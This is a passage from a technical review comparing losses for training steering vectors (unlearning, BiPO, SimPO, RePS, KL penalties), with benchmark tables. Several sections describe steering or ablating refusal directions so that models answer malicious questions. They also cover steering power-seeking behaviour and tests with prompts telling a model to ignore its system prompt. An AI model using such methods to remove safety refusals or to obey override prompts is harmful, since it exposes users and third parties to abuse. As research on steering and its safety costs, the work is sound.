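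A steering vector would therefore probably break the model differently than unlearning does. Unlearning can change the weights so that the model writes gibberish on every prompt, and only reloading the original weights fully reverses this. A long vector would more likely make the model write nearly the same text whatever the prompt, as happened at high steering factors in the previous section. Removing the vector would restore the model completely, and reducing its factor might restore it partly.

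### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is a loss that cannot fall below a fixed value. On TOFU, NPO with an added loss on the retained data was the only method Zhang and colleagues tested that made the model forget 10% of the authors to a meaningful degree while largely preserving its abilities. Its scores levelled off instead of crashing. Welleck and colleagues found that unlikelihood did little damage when mixed with cross-entropy. In a model trained on Wikipedia articles, the share of repeated four-word sequences in its generated text fell from 44% to 28%, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 25.64 to 26.91. Further training on the model's own text cut repetition to 6%, with a perplexity of 26.72.

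However, training with a bounded loss can stop too early. Yin and colleagues examined fourteen unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama-3. In 41 of 42 cases, the unlearned model still favoured the forgotten answers more than a model that had never seen them, and fine-tuning on twenty examples restored much of the forgotten material. They attribute this partly to the vanishing gradient, which means the loss on retained data determines where training ends. Relearning matters less for steering, because anyone able to fine-tune the model could delete the vector. But stopping early could still leave a behaviour only partly suppressed.

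A bounded loss also doesn't guarantee a short vector. With Adam, a gradient of 0.000004 can still move the vector by nearly a full step if the loss has no other term. The shrinking gradient helps most when another term outweighs it, or when some of the unwanted texts still have a high probability and dominate the total gradient.

The floor from the previous section is a cruder way to get a similar effect. With $\max(\log p, c)$ as the loss and $c = -6.9$, training stops lowering a single token's probability once it reaches about one in a thousand. Ren and colleagues' threshold worked on the same principle. A floor is better than stopping after a fixed number of steps, because Zhang and colleagues found that the best stopping point varied from task to task without a clear pattern. However, the vector may damage the model's other abilities before the floor takes effect.

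*BLADE* instead spreads the model's predictions on the forgotten text over more tokens and caps the loss for each token at a set fraction of $\log V$. This suits weight training, where the uncertainty may be limited to the forgotten text and text like it. It seems a poor choice for a steering vector, which could make the model uncertain on all text.

A replacement text addresses the problem more directly, because the loss then rewards a working alternative and not just the absence of something. Cha and colleagues used the model's most likely other token at each position as the replacement. Their loss is $1 + p - q$, where $p$ is the probability of the target token and $q$ that of the replacement, so it lies between 0 and 2. Suppose the target has probability 0.6, the replacement 0.3 and all other tokens 0.1 in total. The gradient of this loss pushes the target's logit down by 0.42, the replacement's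 up by 0.39 and the others up by a total of 0.03. With $\log p$, the figures are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so more of the push goes to tokens that may make no sense. The replacement may still be a synonym of the unwanted word, in which case the model expresses the same idea in slightly different words.

A model trained to produce a fixed replacement text can also produce it in response to unrelated prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to answer "I don't know" to questions about authors they were meant to forget tended to give the same answer to commonsense questions. A replacement that varies with the prompt should do better. The preference losses in the next section pair each unwanted response with a preferred one.

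A loss on a retain set directly penalizes damage to the model's answers on other prompts, using either cross-entropy on the correct answers or a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues combined NPO with a retain loss and varied the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5. General ability rose steadily with the weight, while forgetting improved up to a weight of 2 and then got worse. They suspect that the retain loss preserved the form of an answer while NPO removed the facts.

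With gradient ascent, the same retain loss didn't prevent the collapse. The gradient of the unbounded loss doesn't shrink as the text becomes less likely, so the retain loss has to keep counteracting it, and can do so only on prompts similar to those in the retain set. The results from the digit generator and the Qwen models, whose losses also included terms meant to preserve other abilities, are consistent with this. A retain set is a useful addition to a bounded loss, but it doesn't make an unbounded loss safe.

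Capping the vector's length limits how far it can move any activation. *Stable Forgetting* proposes an equivalent for weight training, passing the trained corrections through a bounded function so that they can't grow indefinitely. A cap would prevent a steering vector's most extreme failures, but it doesn't change the objective. If the loss is still $\log p$, training will tend to use all the length the cap allows and will favour vectors of that length that make the text least likely, including any that do so by damaging the model. Because the possible damage depends on the cap, a researcher would have to set it by testing the steered model on unrelated tasks.

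## What do mixed and preference losses add?

A loss that only lowers the probability of a text doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Training on pairs of responses fixes this by giving each prompt $x$ a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, with a loss that depends on the probabilities of both. In AxBench-style training, the preferred response answers the question while including a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the rejected one answers the same question normally.

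### Adding the two losses together

The simplest way to use a pair is a weighted sum,

$$L(v) = -\log p_v(y^+ \mid x) + \lambda \log p_v(y^- \mid x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much lowering the rejected text counts. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. It makes general damage expensive, because a broken model gives the preferred text a low probability too. Suppose both responses are 20 tokens long, and the unsteered model gives the preferred one a log probability of −40 and the rejected one −14. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the loss is $40 - 7 = 33$. A vector that turns the output into random noise over 100,000 tokens gives each text about −230, and the loss rises to $230 - 115 = 115$. Under the suppression loss alone, the same noise looked like a large improvement.

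The second term still has no lower bound, so the loss can keep falling however small $\lambda$ is. If the preferred text stays at −40 while the rejected text falls to −500, the loss is −210. Shi and colleagues avoided this by using the bounded unlikelihood loss for the rejected caption. A large $\lambda$ also means that breaking the model lowers the loss again. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is 26 for the unsteered model and 0 for noise.

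### Scoring the margin between two texts

With $\lambda = 1$, the weighted sum is the negative of the margin

$$\Delta = \log p_v(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_v(y^- \mid x).$$

A preference loss starts from this margin but passes it through a curve that flattens once the preferred text is well ahead:

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The slope of the loss is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, so $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is the weight that training puts on widening the margin further.

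| Margin $\Delta$ | Loss | Weight on further change |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

With a single pair, the shrinking gradient does little to stop the vector growing, because Adam enlarges small gradients. It matters more with dozens of pairs, because a pair at a margin of 0 gets about 75 times the weight of one at a margin of 5, so training focuses on the pairs the vector still gets wrong.

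The loss depends only on the difference between the two log probabilities, and a vector can widen that difference in several ways. The next table continues the 20-token example.

| Steered model | $\log p_v(y^+)$ | $\log p_v(y^-)$ | $\Delta$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −40 | −14 | −26 | 26 |
| Preferred text becomes likelier | −15 | −20 | 5 | 0.007 |
| Only the rejected text becomes less likely | −40 | −45 | 5 | 0.007 |
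| Both become much less likely | −100 | −105 | 5 | 0.007 |
| Random noise | −230 | −230 | 0 | 0.693 |

Three very different vectors have the same loss, and two of them make the model no more likely to write the preferred text than before. Noise removes almost all of the original loss because it erases the rejected text's initial advantage in likelihood. The gradient also tends to favour suppressing the rejected text as training goes on, because its $1-p$ factor shrinks as the preferred text becomes likelier and grows as the rejected text becomes less likely.

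In concept steering, the rejected text is a good answer to the question, so training a vector to make it less likely can also suppress the model's ordinary way of answering. This may be part of why preference-trained vectors hurt arithmetic even more than cross-entropy ones did in Bao and colleagues' tests.

One remedy is to add cross-entropy on the preferred text to the preference loss, so that the loss is much higher when both texts become unlikely than when the preferred text becomes more likely. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared four such mixed losses with direct preference optimization (DPO), the standard preference loss for fine-tuning a model's weights. All four did worse than DPO in all four settings tested, on a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. But those models learned from broad data to give better answers in general. A vector learning one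 concept from a few dozen pairs can go wrong more easily, so a mixed loss would be worth testing there.

### BiPO: an anchor and two signs

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, adapted DPO to steering vectors. Their loss, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), is

$$L(v) = -\log \sigma\!\left(d\beta\left[\log\frac{p_{dv}(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{dv}(y^- \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

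where $p$ without a subscript is the unsteered model and $\beta$ scales the margin. For each batch, the sign $d$ is 1 or −1 at random.

The fractions compare the steered model with the unsteered one, so the loss depends on how much steering has changed the relative probability of the two texts, rather than on which text is now more likely. The unsteered probabilities don't depend on $v$, so they only shift each pair's margin by a constant. With this shift, the margin starts at zero for every pair, however improbable the preferred text was.

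The sign $d$ trains the vector in both directions. When $d = -1$, training subtracts the vector and the two responses swap roles, so $-v$ must make the rejected text more likely. This guards against some kinds of damage. With $\beta = 0.1$, the noise from the table, which shifts the balance by 26 towards the preferred text, lowers the loss for $d = 1$ from 0.693 to 0.07, so the anchor alone does not stop noise from scoring well. But if subtracting the vector also produces noise, the loss for $d = -1$ is 2.67 and the average of the two is 1.37, about twice the loss of a zero vector. A vector with the same effect in both directions can never have a lower loss than a zero vector, but one that breaks the model differently in each direction still can.

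Cao and colleagues trained BiPO vectors on Llama-2-7b-chat and had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 4 how strongly the answers showed a behaviour. Adding the vector for power-seeking raised the average rating from 1.67 to 2.38, and subtracting it lowered the average to 1.2. The same model answered 73% of a set of malicious questions with a BiPO vector, but none when unsteered or steered with mean-difference vectors. Subtracting that BiPO vector cut the success rate of adversarial prompts from 16% to 0%.

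Steering with the vectors for four personas barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which stayed between 45.4% and 46.0%, compared with 45.9% without steering. But the test used only multipliers of 1 and −1, and some vectors had little effect on behaviour at that strength. For example, the vector for "corrigible-less-HHH" (accepting changes that make the model less helpful, honest and harmless) raised its behaviour score only from 1.5 to 1.62.

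### SimPO: average probabilities and no anchor

SimPO, the loss Meng and colleagues proposed for fine-tuning weights, drops the unsteered model and compares average log probabilities per token:

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log p(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\gamma$ is a target margin that shifts where the loss levels off.

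Dividing by length matters because a longer text has a lower total log probability even when each token is likely. If the preferred response is longer, training on totals has to inflate the probabilities of its tokens to make up the difference. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, their Mistral model's win rate on the same benchmark fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and it wrote long, repetitive text. Setting $\gamma$ to zero reduced the win rate less, to 16.8%.

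A larger $\gamma$ made the model better at ranking held-out pairs, but the quality of its own answers rose and then fell. The average likelihood of the preferred responses dropped as $\gamma$ increased, while training widened the margin, so the loophole in the table above also occurs in practice.

### RePS: one operation to add, another to suppress

Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), the loss in Wu and colleagues' paper, combines BiPO's two directions with SimPO's averages. It treats adding a concept and suppressing it as different operations. To add the concept, training adds $v$ at a randomly drawn positive factor, and the margin is

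$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^+|}\log p_v(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^-|}\log p_v(y^- \mid x),$$

$$\beta^+ = \max\big(\log p(y^- \mid x) - \log p(y^+ \mid x),\; 1\big).$$

The weight $\beta^+$ is large when the concept text is much less likely than the ordinary answer under the unsteered model. In the running example it is $-14 + 40 = 26$. The unsteered margin is $26 \times (-2) + 0.7 = -51.3$ and the margin for random noise is −287.5, so noise is now far worse than no steering. Raising the average log probability of the concept text adds 26 times as much to the margin as lowering that of the ordinary answer by the same amount, which largely closes the suppression loophole.

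The drawback is that the loss's push hardly weakens as the vector improves. Even the good vector from the table, which raises the concept text's log probability from −40 to −15, has a margin of −18.5. With the ordinary answer at −20, the margin reaches zero only when the average token of the concept text has a probability of about 0.96. If Wu and colleagues computed the weight from total log probabilities, as in their formula, this half of RePS behaves much like cross-entropy with a slight push away from the ordinary answer. That would fit their finding that RePS and cross-entropy vectors for the same concept point in similar directions.

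To suppress the concept, training doesn't subtract $v$. It uses directional ablation, but only on activations that contain a positive amount of the direction:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\max(h \cdot v, 0)}{\|v\|^2}\, v.$$

With $v = (2, 0)$, the activation $(-3, 4)$ stays as it is, whereas ordinary ablation would turn it into $(0, 4)$. The second margin, $\Delta^-$, has the two responses swapped, so the ordinary answer should be the likelier one after this removal. Its weight $\beta^-$ is almost always 1, because the model already favours the ordinary answer. The full loss is

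$$L = -\log\sigma(\Delta^+) - \log\sigma(\Delta^-).$$

Doubling the length of $v$ doesn't change the removal, so the suppression term shapes only the vector's direction.

### Should the loss be anchored to the original model?

Wu and colleagues argue that BiPO's anchor is a mistake for steering because it keeps the steered model close to the original. People often want to add behaviours that the original model is very unlikely to produce, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to a programming question.

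BiPO measures its margin relative to the unsteered model, so the weight on further change can become small while the concept text is still much less likely than the ordinary answer. Suppose a concept text of 100 tokens has a log probability of −250 and the ordinary answer has −70, a gap of 180. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in Wu and colleagues' tests, the BiPO margin reaches 5 once steering has narrowed the gap by 50. The weight is then 0.007, although the concept text is still less likely than the ordinary answer by a factor of $e^{130}$. Without the unsteered model as a reference, a loss on the same totals would still have a weight close to 1.

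The case for an anchor comes from work on fine-tuning weights. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), SimPO's trade-off is that the model is freer to collapse or drift, especially under aggressive training. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained without an anchor could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. They didn't see this happen, and the model's KL divergence from its starting point stayed fairly small. They credit a small learning rate, training data from many domains and language models' general robustness.

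The first two of those conditions don't carry over to steering. Wu and colleagues' pairs all push towards a single concept, and their training steps can shift an activation a long way. SimPO also saves memory by not needing a second model, but that doesn't matter for steering, because the reference is the same frozen model with the vector switched off. RePS needs that model's probabilities anyway to calculate $\beta^+$.

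Dropping the anchor from BiPO removes little protection against drift. The anchor constrains only the relative likelihood of two texts, so both can become far less likely without changing the loss, and the loss has no term for other prompts. Penalising drift directly on unrelated prompts would be a better safeguard.

The experiments don't isolate the anchor's effect. On AxBench, BiPO vectors scored 0.217 on Gemma-2 9B at layer 20 and RePS vectors scored 0.892, but Wu and colleagues trained BiPO at a fixed factor of 1 and RePS at randomly drawn factors. The two losses also differ in length normalisation, weighting and the method of suppression. A fixed factor of 1 also seems to have hurt AxBench's cross-entropy vectors, so it may explain much of BiPO's low score.

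Wu and colleagues also cite a report that BiPO is less effective on production-sized models, based on tests on Google's Gemini. Size alone doesn't rule it out, since *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used BiPO with $\beta = 0.1$ to train vectors for relationship-seeking behaviour on Llama-3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion weights. BiPO can also make some drastic changes, as shown by the 73% of malicious questions that the steered model answered. It seems to work for attitudes and refusals, where the unsteered model can already write either response, and to work poorly for inserting an unrelated topic, which is roughly what the arithmetic predicts.

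### Scores on AxBench

The table gives overall steering scores for vectors added to every token. Wu and colleagues tested Gemma models, and Bao and colleagues tested Qwen models.

| Model and layer | BiPO | Cross-entropy | RePS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.698 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.731 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 1.075 |
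| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 1.072 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | – | 1.219 | 1.230 | 1.486 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | – | 1.228 | 1.269 | 1.547 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 | – | 0.798 | 0.947 | 1.060 |

RePS beats cross-entropy in every row, by 13% to 19% at the better Gemma-2 layers and on Qwen, but by only 1% and 3% on the Gemma-3 models. Wu and colleagues suspect that their larger hyperparameter search on Gemma-3 helped both losses. When they repeated identical runs, the top scores differed by up to 0.05, more than either Gemma-3 gap. The Gemma-3 and Qwen rows average over 100 concepts instead of 500.

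Each vector was trained on 72 pairs of responses. Wu and colleagues took the AxBench examples that express a concept and generated an ordinary answer to each example's instruction. In Bao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini wrote both responses in each pair and also graded the steered model's answers. It may favour its own style, which all the vectors learned. This doesn't obviously favour one loss over the other, but it makes the absolute scores less trustworthy.

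The choice of training settings may have slightly favored RePS. Wu and colleagues gave each loss the same budget, 72 runs for Gemma-2, and evaluated the runs on three concepts. They chose these by training RePS vectors on ten random concepts and keeping the three whose scores best tracked the average. The three concepts were therefore selected to represent how RePS vectors perform on AxBench, but they were also used to tune cross-entropy.

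Better training of the steering factor shrinks the gap between losses. When Bao and colleagues trained the factor together with the direction, the score for cross-entropy rose from 0.663 to 0.736 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.798 to 0.919 on Qwen. The preference loss still scored higher, at 0.769 and 0.982, but its lead fell from 0.093 to 0.033 on Gemma and from 0.149 to 0.063 on Qwen.

RePS also failed differently at high strength. At a factor of 40, the cross-entropy vector for positive sentiments produced strings of single words, while the RePS vector produced phrases and broken sentences about joy and sunshine. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that RePS vectors encode whole sequences more than individual words. But the fluency grades for the two losses followed similar curves, so neither text was usable.

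There is little evidence about which part of RePS helps. Wu and colleagues tried training without the suppression term and found that this worked worse. They also tried adding pairs in which the prompt asks for the concept and the preferred answer leaves it out, which didn't help. They made both choices while searching for settings and report no scores for them. RePS also doesn't beat cross-entropy for every kind of intervention. With LoReFT, a more flexible method that edits activations with small trained matrices, cross-entropy scored higher than RePS on Gemma-2-2B at layer 10 (0.768 against 0.758) and on Gemma-3-12B (0.714 against 0.651).

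Preference losses are also harder to tune because the scaling coefficient changes the loss itself, so a lower validation loss at one coefficient doesn't mean a better vector than at another. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) had this problem when training refusal vectors on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. It picked the vector with the lowest loss at each coefficient, then compared those vectors using a separate match score. Cross-entropy doesn't need this second step when the only aim is to choose the lowest loss.

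### Suppressing a concept

RePS should have its clearest advantage in suppression, since it trains on suppression explicitly. Wu and colleagues tested this by rewriting ordinary questions to demand the concept, then steering with a negative factor. They reversed the concept grade, so that leaving the concept out scored 2, and combined it with the other two grades as before. However, the test subtracts the vector, whereas the suppression term trains it for a different operation, removing the direction.

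| Model and layer | Cross-entropy | RePS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 1.211 | 1.205 | 1.397 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.936 | 0.929 | 1.396 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.154 | 1.100 | 1.447 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.862 | 0.834 | 1.431 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 0.912 | 1.035 | 1.297 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 0.940 | 1.031 | 1.258 |

Cross-entropy was slightly better on all the Gemma-2 models, and RePS was better on the Gemma-3 models. The cross-entropy vectors were trained without negative factors or rejected answers, so subtracting a vector that adds a concept seems to suppress the concept reasonably well however the vector was trained. Instructing the model not to mention the concept worked better than either method.

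The ranking changed when users tried to override the instruction. Wu and colleagues tested 20 rules that a program can mostly check, such as "respond with emojis" or "use only capital letters", with prompts that told the model to ignore its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. On Gemma-3-27B, an instruction placed before the question scored 0.275, the cross-entropy vector 0.700 and the RePS vector 0.734. RePS beat cross-entropy in five of the six comparisons, by 0.034 to 0.142. Larger models resisted the attack less when the defence was a prompt, probably because they also follow the attacker's instructions better.

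Without the attack, cross-entropy suppressed the same rules better in five of six cases. Both losses did well on rules that change the text visibly, such as answering in another language, and poorly on rules that require the past tense or the passive voice. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the visible rules differ more from what the model normally writes, so the examples give the vector a stronger training signal.

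## How does a KL penalty protect unrelated behaviour, and what does it cost?

The losses described so far score only the texts that a vector should make more or less likely. A vector can do well on those texts and still ruin the model's arithmetic, as Bao and colleagues' vectors did. A KL penalty raises the loss when steering also changes the model's answers to the prompts in a retain set:

$$L(v) = L_{\text{target}}(v) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\text{KL}(P_t \,\|\, Q_t).$$

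Here $P_t$ and $Q_t$ are the next-token distributions of the unsteered and steered models at position $t$ of the retain text, $N$ is the number of positions scored, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight.

In practice it works like this:

1. Before training, the unsteered model answers each retain prompt. The researcher saves the answers and the probabilities behind each token.
2. At every training step, the steered model reads some of the retain prompts together with the saved answers and produces its own probabilities for each token.
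3. The training code computes the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, averages it over positions, multiplies it by $\lambda$ and adds it to the target loss.

The KL penalty uses the unsteered model's outputs as targets for the retain prompts, so nobody has to write answers for them, but it preserves the model's mistakes along with its abilities. It also needs an extra pass through the model at each step, which roughly doubles the computation if the retain batch is as large as the target batch.

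### Choosing the prompts

Retain prompts should be ones whose answers should stay the same under steering. Such prompts are hard to find when the vector is meant to make the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to any question, because a KL penalty on ordinary questions would then penalise the target behaviour itself.

A KL penalty can be restricted to certain tokens. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) starts from a steering vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests less often, and trains a corrected version. Its penalty includes only the KL terms for tokens typical of refusals, so it ignores other changes in wording. Suppose the unsteered model would begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" with probability 0.9. If steering lowers this to 0.3, the term for "Sorry" is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.3) \approx 0.99$. If steering raises it to 0.95,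 the term is about −0.05, so the partial sum can be negative, unlike the full KL divergence. Another loss term keeps the output close to that of the original steered model on prompts where the steering should have its effect.

### Choosing the tokens

The scored text is usually the unsteered model's own answer, and researchers have to decide how much of it to use. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) scored 30 positions per prompt, made up of the last token before the answer and the answer's first 29 tokens. At the last token before the answer, the model predicts the answer's first word, which often determines whether it will answer or refuse. Without that position, the penalty would not directly protect this decision.

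The penalty also depends on how the KL is averaged. Suppose steering changes a 10-token answer badly, with a KL of 1 at each token, and leaves a 90-token answer untouched. Averaged over all 100 tokens, the penalty is 0.1. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages within each answer first and then across answers, which gives 0.5 and keeps long answers from outweighing short ones.

### Choosing the order

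The two orders of the KL divergence penalise different mistakes. Steering might raise a word's probability from one in a million to 0.1, or lower it from 0.1 to one in a million.

| Effect of steering | KL(unsteered ‖ steered) | KL(steered ‖ unsteered) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts a word (0.000001 → 0.1) | 0.105 | 1.056 |
| Removes a word (0.1 → 0.000001) | 1.056 | 0.105 |

KL(unsteered ‖ steered), the order used by Wollschläger and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, mainly penalises steering that makes likely tokens unlikely. When the unsteered model is certain of the next token, as it may be with a digit in a worked sum, this penalty reduces to cross-entropy on that token. KL(steered ‖ unsteered) mainly penalises steering that makes unlikely tokens likely. The first order seems better for protecting abilities, and the second for keeping the steered concept out of unrelated answers. If steering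 changes the probabilities only slightly, the two orders give nearly the same penalty.

### Why doubling the length quadruples the penalty

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, derive a simple approximation for the penalty. Let $z$ be the unsteered model's logits at one position and $\Delta$ the change that steering makes to them. With $A(z) = \ln \sum_i e^{z_i}$, the log probability of token $i$ is $z_i - A(z)$, so

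$$\ln P_i - \ln Q_i = A(z+\Delta) - A(z) - \Delta_i.$$

Averaging over tokens, weighted by $P_i$, gives the KL divergence:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = A(z+\Delta) - A(z) - \sum_i P_i \Delta_i.$$

For small $\Delta$, $A(z+\Delta)$ is approximately $A(z) + \sum_i P_i\Delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}_P(\Delta)$, where $\text{Var}_P(\Delta)$ is the variance of the logit changes when tokens are drawn from $P$. The first-order terms cancel, leaving

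$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}_P(\Delta).$$

If "Yes" and "No" each have probability 0.5 and steering raises the logit of "Yes" by 1, the variance of the logit change is 0.25. The approximation gives a KL of 0.125, and the exact value is 0.120. If steering raises both logits by 1, the probabilities don't change, so the variance and the KL are zero.

A short vector changes the logits by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each logit responds to each entry of the activation. Substituting this gives

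$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top F v, \qquad F = J^\top\big(\text{diag}(P) - PP^\top\big)J.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to a change in the activations in each direction. Entesari and colleagues add their vectors just before the output, where $J$ is the matrix that turns activations into logits. For a vector added at a middle layer, the formula has the same form, but $J$ also includes the effect of the later layers. For a whole retain set, $F$ is averaged over all scored positions.

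Doubling the vector's length doubles $\alpha v$ and so quadruples the penalty. The benefit at the target grows only in proportion to length at first. If $g$ is the direction in which the target loss falls fastest, with a size equal to that slope, then a small vector $\alpha v$ lowers the target loss by about $\alpha\, g^\top v$. The best trade between this gain and the penalty is

$$\alpha v = \frac{1}{\lambda} F^{-1} g.$$

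So the penalty also sets the vector's length, provided that steering in any direction changes the model's outputs on the retain set. Without the penalty, cross-entropy on a short target keeps falling as the vector gets longer. Doubling $\lambda$ halves the best length, at least while the approximation holds.

The approximation is inaccurate for long vectors, where it can be too low or too high. If the logit of a one-in-a-million token rises by 5, the exact KL is about 11 times the approximate value. If the logit of "Yes" in the example above rises by 10, the exact KL is 4.3, but the approximation gives 12.5. Training with the exact KL divergence avoids these errors, but the formula is still useful for understanding what the penalty favours.

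### A longer vector can do less damage

The formula's most useful consequence is about direction. Take an activation with two entries, where the output on retain prompts is 100 times as sensitive to the second as to the first, and a target loss that falls twice as fast along the second:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 100\end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without a penalty, gradient descent initially moves along $g$. The vector $(1, 2)$ lowers the target loss by $1 + 4 = 5$ and gives a KL divergence of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 \times 1 + 100 \times 4) = 200.5$. The direction that lowers the target loss most for a given KL divergence is $F^{-1}g = (1, 0.02)$. Scaling it to lower the target loss by 5 as well gives about $(4.81, 0.096)$.

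| Vector | Length | Gain on target | KL on retain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 2)$, without a penalty | 2.24 | 5 | 200.5 |
| $(4.81, 0.096)$, with a penalty | 4.81 | 5 | 12.0 |

The unpenalised direction produces about 17 times as much KL for the same gain, even though its vector is less than half as long. A penalty on length alone would have led to $(1, 2)$, since that is the shortest vector with a gain of 5.

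Entesari and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty on LFM2.5-1.2B, a small chat model, using 100 prompts from a dataset of human preferences. Unlike in ordinary steering, they trained a separate vector for each token of each answer, to raise the score a reward model gave the answer. They measured KL on the unsteered model's answers and summed it over each whole answer.

| Penalty | Best reward | Total length of the vectors | KL |
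|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.31 | 475 | 162 |
| Fisher approximation | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| KL itself | 8.49 | 459 | 120 |
| Squared length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |

The best of 256 unsteered answers scored 8.89 on average, and neither the length penalty nor the exact KL penalty beat that. The length penalty almost eliminated the KL because it kept the vectors too short to help. Entesari and colleagues don't identify why the exact KL penalty did worse than its approximation. They tested one configuration of each, so a different weight might have changed the ranking. Rewards also varied by about 3 points between prompts, far more than the gaps between methods.

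*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) supports the same idea for steering without training. Steering that accounted for how the output probabilities respond to each direction changed off-target predictions less than moving the activation in a straight line did.

The formula can also set the strength of a vector whose direction is already fixed. For a KL budget of $\varepsilon$, the largest allowed scaling factor is $\sqrt{2\varepsilon / v^\top F v}$. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) uses a more cautious bound that also allows for curvature, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ per token. Its mean-difference vector, built from 50 pairs of wordy and concise solutions, shortened the reasoning of three models, by as much as 67% on GSM8K, without reducing accuracy. The bound isn't guaranteed to hold for every token, because the paper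 estimates its two constants from 50 activations, using the median for one and the 95th percentile for the other. The budget also adds up across tokens, reaching a total KL of 1 over 1,000 tokens.

### Refusal Direction Optimization

The most detailed test of a KL penalty on a single trained direction is Refusal Direction Optimization (RDO), the method in Wollschläger and colleagues' paper. They trained a single direction to control refusal both when added and when ablated, as Arditi and colleagues' mean-difference direction does. The loss has three terms:

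- A cross-entropy term, with weight 1.0, for the effect of ablating the direction.
- A cross-entropy term, with weight 0.2, for the effect of adding it.
- A KL penalty, with weight 1.0, that compares the model's answers to harmless prompts before and after ablation.

Here the retain set doesn't conflict with the target, because the model already answers harmless prompts and removing its tendency to refuse should not change those answers. Wollschläger and colleagues drew these prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and training converged before it had gone through all 1,184 prompts once. They rescaled the direction to length 1 after each step, so the penalty affects only where the vector points, which is all that matters for ablation.

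Arditi and colleagues found that ablating the mean-difference direction does little harm to scores on most benchmarks but lowers scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The side effects of ablation were later tested on seven chat models with the same benchmark.

| Model | Unsteered | Mean difference | RDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
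| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.4 | 67.9 |

RDO reduced the drop in TruthfulQA accuracy by about 40% on average, with a range from 10% on Qwen2.5 3B to 61% on Qwen2.5 14B, but accuracy still fell on all seven models. A low KL on benign prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that benchmark scores won't fall. TruthfulQA questions often invite a false answer, and a good reply may have to reject the premise. That is closer to refusing than anything a typical Alpaca instruction calls for, which may be why the retain set protected accuracy only partly.

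Neither the RDO direction nor the mean difference changed any score on general knowledge, science questions or arithmetic by more than 2.7 points, and RDO usually stayed closer to the unsteered model. On Qwen2.5 3B, however, RDO scored lower than the mean difference on both science questions (41.6 against 42.7, with 42.8 unsteered) and arithmetic (59.5 against 60.3, with 61.2 unsteered).

These comparisons don't isolate the penalty, because RDO, unlike the mean difference, is also trained. Wollschläger and colleagues came closer in a separate test on Qwen2.5 3B, where they changed only the weight of the KL penalty and measured the average change over all four benchmarks. Raising the weight to 4 steadily reduced side effects and barely weakened the effect on refusal, but beyond 4 the effect on refusal collapsed. Several weights beat the mean difference on both measures, so the result doesn't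 depend on a single setting. The limit of 4 comes from one model and may not apply to others.

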